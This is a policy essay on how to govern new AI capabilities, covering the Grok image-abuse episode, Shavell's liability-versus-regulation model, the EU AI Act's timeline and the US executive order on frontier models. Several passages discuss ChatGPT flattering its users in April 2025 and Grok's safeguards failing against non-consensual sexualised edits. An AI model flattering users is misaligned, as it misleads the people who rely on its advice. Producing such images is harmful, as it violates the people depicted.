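The Reuters test shows that xAI could have learned most of what it needed to know without involving strangers. Nine reporters, using their own faces and fewer than a hundred requests, found that the safeguards didn't work. xAI could have paid volunteers to do the same before launch. That would have shown that nothing was stopping people from misusing the feature, though not how many would. Releasing a product to find out what people will do with it is much easier to defend when consenting testers have already tried the obvious abuses.

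### Harm and offence

Jang's distinction between discomfort and real-world harm is useful here, although the line can be hard to draw. Offence is a viewer's reaction to a picture. A tasteless cartoon of an invented bishop, for example, may offend thousands of people without harming any of them. Harm leaves someone worse off or violates one of their rights, whether or not any viewer minds, so a sexualised picture of a colleague harms her even if everyone who receives it enjoys it.

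A filter for offensive content would have missed much of what went wrong with Grok. The harm came from making pictures of people in bikinis, for example, without their consent. The sight of a bikini is harmless, and millions of people post such pictures of themselves. Fontana and colleagues found that only 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while 54% involved putting the person in a sexualised outfit (a conversation could include both). A ban on nudity alone, which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought reasonable, would have let many of these pictures through.

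What people find offensive also varies from place to place, so it is a poor basis for a worldwide rule. Willison (2025) welcomed Jang's post in a note with the same title, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, and recalled that when OpenAI had few serious competitors, it felt as if San Francisco's values "were being pushed on the entire world". This is a good reason to allow jokes about religion or politics that some staff dislike, but it doesn't justify allowing sexual pictures of unwilling people, whose objection isn't a matter of taste.

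Hate symbols are harder to judge, because the same image can teach or threaten. A swastika in a history lesson may upset a pupil and still teach the class something, but the same swastika sent to a Jewish family with a picture of their house is a threat. OpenAI's rule is based on signs of praise in the request and the picture, which is sensible, but those signs don't show who will receive the result. A generator that allows swastikas for lessons will therefore sometimes help someone make a threat. Since swastikas are easy to find or draw, refusing all of them would prevent very little of that harm and would lose the lesson, so allowing them seems right. A request that combines a swastika with a picture of someone's house deserves more suspicion.

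The EU's new ban follows the distinction fairly closely. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. An ordinary image editor stays legal if its safeguards are good enough. Regulators will have to decide what counts as reasonable, and to do so they will need to know how many abusive images the safeguards miss and how many harmless ones they block.

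## Choosing between prior approval, staged access, withdrawal and liability

A ban, like the EU's on nudification systems, is one of several ways to limit the harm an AI capability does. A government can also require approval before release, order a company to withdraw a system that proves harmful, make the company pay for harm afterwards, or help other people defend themselves. A developer can release the system to a few users first. These options differ in how much someone has to know about the capability's effects, and how early they have to know it.

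| Instrument | What somebody has to know | When | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | That the use is nearly always harmful | Before or after the first harm | The authority, that someone broke the ban |
| Prior approval | How much harm and good the system will do | Before release | The developer, that the system is safe enough |
| Capability threshold that triggers safeguards | What the model can do, and which abilities are dangerous | Before release | Under a cautious rule, the developer, that the model falls short of it |
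| Staged or vetted access | Whom to trust, or which harms a small release would reveal | During release | Applicants, that they are trustworthy, and the developer, that it can safely admit more |
| Regulatory sandbox | Which harms a supervised trial would reveal | Before full release | The developer, to the regulator supervising the trial |
| Monitoring with power to withdraw | What harm is happening, and why | After release | The authority, that there is a breach or a serious risk |
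| Liability | Who caused a harm, and how large it was | After harm | The victim, that the developer caused it |
| Resilience | Which attacks or failures are likely, whatever causes them | At any time | Nobody, though someone has to justify the cost |

Prior approval is the most demanding of the four options, because an approver who wanted to judge net harm would have to estimate the misuse, the benefits and other people's responses before anyone had used the system. A capability threshold avoids these estimates because it is based on what the model can do, which a laboratory can test, but a model's abilities only partly determine the harm.

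Vetting users for access requires knowing more about the users than about the model. Because vetting keeps out most attackers, the trial provides little evidence of what attackers would do. Admitting a random sample of users would provide more evidence but risk more harm. In a sandbox, the regulator sees the trial results directly, so it relies less on the developer's account.

Resilience requires the least knowledge about AI. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack no matter which model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

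### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four factors that matter when a government chooses between regulating safety in advance and relying on lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage in running costs because courts act only after somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to check everybody.

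The other three appear in a model that Shavell (1983) set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if victims sue with probability q and the company owns assets worth y, the company will minimise

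$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h,\,y)$$

It therefore takes only as much care as it would if the harm were q times h, or q times y if the harm h is larger than y, the value of everything it owns.

A regulator can require care directly, even if no one would sue or the company couldn't pay damages. But the regulator in the model can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average harm. The most dangerous companies then take too little care and the safest take too much.

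In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, and the best uniform standard makes each company spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, and also at $70,000 and 65%. The standard does better when companies have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time.

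Using a safety standard and liability together is usually best. In the $80,000 case, the regulator can lower the standard to $70. The lower standard affects only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits makes the others spend more than $70 anyway. This works only if companies that meet the standard can still be sued, which is a good reason not to give developers immunity in return for official approval. In the $60,000 case, liability is so weak that the standard has to stay at $86.12, and lawsuits add nothing.

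The model assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do and that the regulator knows the average, but with a new AI capability, both the company and the regulator may be guessing. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something companies don't about the danger. If companies underestimate the danger, liability works even worse, but if they overestimate it, they may take more than enough care without any regulation.

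He leaves out the benefits of the risky activity. A developer that paid for all of a capability's harm but collected only part of its benefit would hold back some capabilities worth having.

### A diffuse harm and a catastrophic one

A chatbot that flatters its users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, can do a little harm to many people. A company such as OpenAI could pay for that harm, and it knows far more about users' conversations than any regulator. But few victims would sue. Most wouldn't realise that they had received bad advice, and someone who quit a job because of the chatbot would struggle to prove it. Shavell describes the same problem of proof with lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, X-rays or natural causes. He adds that harm can be spread across so many people that no single victim finds it worth suing.

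In an invented example, two million people lose $300 each, or $600 million in total, and the company expects to pay 1% of that. A $20 million safeguard that halves the harm would save society $300 million but save the company only $3 million, so the company won't buy it.

A regulator would have trouble setting a standard before release, because nobody knows how much flattery is too much, but it could require companies to measure flattery and publish the results. Monitoring with the power to withdraw probably suits this case best, since the fault is visible in conversations and the company can undo the release. Liability is more useful for the rare severe cases, such as a teenager's death, where a family has strong reasons to sue and the conversations provide evidence. Even then, causation is hard to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that this is already a problem in healthcare,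 where a human directly supervises the AI.

In the catastrophic case, a model helps someone start an epidemic. If the epidemic does $1 trillion of damage and the developer has $100 billion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of the damage. It also has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. A start-up with $1 billion could lose at most a thousandth of the damage.

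Knowledge is also more evenly divided here. The developer knows its model best, but governments may know more about weapons and the people who want them. All of this favours regulating in advance and adding liability as a supplement.

Some writers would strengthen liability by making insurance compulsory, because a company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums based on risk would make the company pay for expected losses each year, before any disaster happens. It cites strong evidence that companies take less care to prevent environmental damage they couldn't pay for, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

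*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a cap. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap need not make it much less careful, and insurers are more willing to cover a limited loss.

An insurer has to price the risk before a disaster, which is difficult because there is hardly any record to estimate it from. If the insurer thinks a $100 billion loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the annual premium should be at least $10 million. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium should be at least $100 million. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for the most advanced AI, argues that the harms are too hidden for liability to make companies take full account of them. That criticism is fair, but it also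 applies to approval, because officials usually won't foresee harms that insurers can't.

### European duties before and after marketing

The EU's AI Act combines most of these instruments. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the current implementation dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on particular practices |
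| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the postponed parts |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025, and a deadline for national sandboxes |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing |
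| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Developers of high-risk systems face the heaviest duties before marketing. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, they must manage risks and quality, document the system, keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight, and assess whether the system conforms to the rules.

The Act largely leaves assessment to developers, including for general-purpose models, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that argued for working backwards from harms. The main exception is AI that serves as a safety component of a product or is itself such a product, which needs an outside check.

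Checking a system before deployment is much easier if it has one task than if it is a chatbot. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that testers can run a credit-scoring system on past cases whose outcomes they already know. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so rules for such models tend to rely on features like size and computing power, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate uses and the other conditions that lead to harm.

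Even for high-risk systems, European authorities had trouble settling the details in advance. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), explains that the technical standards were late and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers postponed the deadline by 16 months for systems in areas such as hiring.

Authorities can sometimes act once a system is on the market without proving harm. Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will be able to restrict or recall a system whose developer persistently fails to register it or supply its documents, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 83*. *Article 93*, on the Commission's website, lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The practical details are also incomplete here,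 as the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after sale.

The ban that took effect on December 2 requires less forecasting. Developers can still build the capability, but the ban restricts what they put on the market. A system made for another purpose falls under the ban if abusive images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The developer must also respond to misuse it observes or others report. After Grok, no developer of an image editor can plausibly call this abuse unforeseeable. But the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures.

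### Early access and unofficial licensing in the United States

The American approach is formally voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

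Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order therefore combines a capability threshold with vetted access. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal website Lawfare, argues that a licensing system nevertheless exists in practice. The events of June support this. Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). A company that saw this has good reason to ask permission even if no law requires it. The Center for American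 Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The system's reach is unclear because the government reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Both June interventions came before the framework was finished, so although they are good evidence that the government can hold up a release, they are weak evidence that it now reviews releases routinely.

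The legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and that the order doesn't invoke one. The government used export controls against Anthropic instead. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", because there was no agreed threshold from which Anthropic could tell beforehand what would count as too dangerous.

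That criticism is convincing. Under formal licensing, developers at least know what evidence to gather, and outsiders can see whether officials treat companies alike. If the framework is unpublished, a developer may have to satisfy the government without knowing exactly what to prove.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI has since called for mandatory national requirements, based on capability and with independent assessments, for the few laboratories that build the most capable models. Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, acknowledges that these laboratories now "largely set their own rules". Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

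### Open-weight models

Most of these instruments assume that the developer still controls the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model, choose its users or see what they do on their own computers. Much more therefore depends on the decision whether to publish and on society's defences afterwards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

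This is a reason to demand more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a hosted service. How much more depends on what is already available. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would do 10 units of net harm a month and a rival will publish an equivalent in eight months. Publishing now adds 80 units of harm, because any harm after those eight months would have happened anyway. If an equivalent is already public, publishing adds almost no harm.

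The first open release of a dangerous capability is therefore the one most worth stopping. But a developer can always claim that a rival is about to publish, and if several developers reason this way, they may cause the release that each predicted. Before accepting this claim, the assessor should want evidence that an equivalent model exists or will very soon, and that it has the same dangerous abilities.

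A government also can't easily stop a foreign developer from publishing first. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models. It quotes Joseph Hoefer, a policy consultant, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework depends on developers' cooperation, which the United States can't expect from laboratories in rival countries.

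American law may prevent stricter rules for open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway. If courts treat weights as speech, the government will probably have to justify blocking their publication, instead of the developer having to justify publishing them.

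Under the EU's new image ban, a developer's response to misuse must be reasonable given how it distributed the system, presumably because a developer can do less once the weights are public. Its safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Further training can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, so how much this rule demands depends heavily on whether regulators count such training as a significant modification.

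A ban on all open-weight models would be much too broad. OpenAI's Lehane notes that most of them compete on cost, control and speed rather than on being the most capable, and that they are useful for organisations that need to keep their data on their own machines. This support for open models is a little more persuasive because OpenAI sells closed ones, although it has also published some open models.

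### Restricting in advance or strengthening defences

In his article for the Centre for Future Generations, Janků adds that a safety test can go out of date if developers later connect the model to new tools or let it keep learning. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its developer decides whether to release it, so a check at release may come too late. He thinks competition makes these problems worse. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after engineers disabled its emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious compared with competitors.

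The best reply is that an approver who lacks evidence will decide on some other basis. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a choke point on releases "will inevitably become a tool of political power", and prefers voluntary government testing. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the Fable 5 episode makes the worry hard to dismiss. The reply is stronger against requiring approval for every advanced model than against a short, public list of restricted abilities, which gives officials less room for favouritism.

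Resilience protects even against models that nobody tested or approved, including foreign and open ones. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. AB 1864, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. Screening would hinder someone trying to build a virus whether they learned how from a textbook or a chatbot.

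But defences take time to build, and some harms can't be defended against. Software maintainers, for example, have fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. A woman can't protect herself in advance from a colleague who wants to make a fake sexual picture of her. Resilience also shifts much of the burden from the developer to hospitals and volunteers. Temporary restrictions and resilience work better together, because a delay helps much more if defenders use it to prepare.

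### Who decides, and who has to prove it

Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and know it sooner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that some of this information is hard to convey even when the law requires developers to share it. One response is a safety case, in which the developer writes a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and someone else checks it for flaws.

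Developers also profit from release. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulation is meant to find. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, OpenAI missed ChatGPT's flattery partly because none of its launch tests measured it.

Regulators are more independent, but they lack the developers' data and the users' knowledge of how they will use a system. Independent assessors could help with the lack of data, but they cannot supply knowledge that will exist only after people use the system. Two other California bills that OpenAI endorsed, SB 813 and AB 1405, would set rules for these assessors.

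When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 new capabilities are net beneficial and 20 are net harmful, and that there is conclusive evidence for 30% of each group. If developers have to prove benefit, the regulator blocks all 70 unclear cases, including 56 beneficial ones. If the regulator has to prove harm, all 70 go ahead, including 14 harmful ones. Putting the burden on developers is better only if the average harmful capability does more than four times as much harm as the average beneficial one does good.

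The figure of four comes from the starting odds of 80 to 20, and would be the same if conclusive evidence were available for 10% or 60% of cases. But the answer also depends on whether a release can be reversed. After a release, use may reveal some of the 14 harmful capabilities in time to withdraw them, whereas refusing a capability produces little evidence that the refusal was a mistake, because nobody is allowed to use it. This is a reason to make the regulator prove harm when a release is easy to undo, and to make the developer prove safety when a release is hard to undo and the possible harm is catastrophic.

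Whoever has the burden of proof needs access to the evidence. If a regulator must prove that a chatbot does harm but only the developer can see the conversations, the chatbot will usually stay on the market. The July amendment to the AI Act partly addresses this by letting the EU's AI Office request information from companies and inspect their premises.
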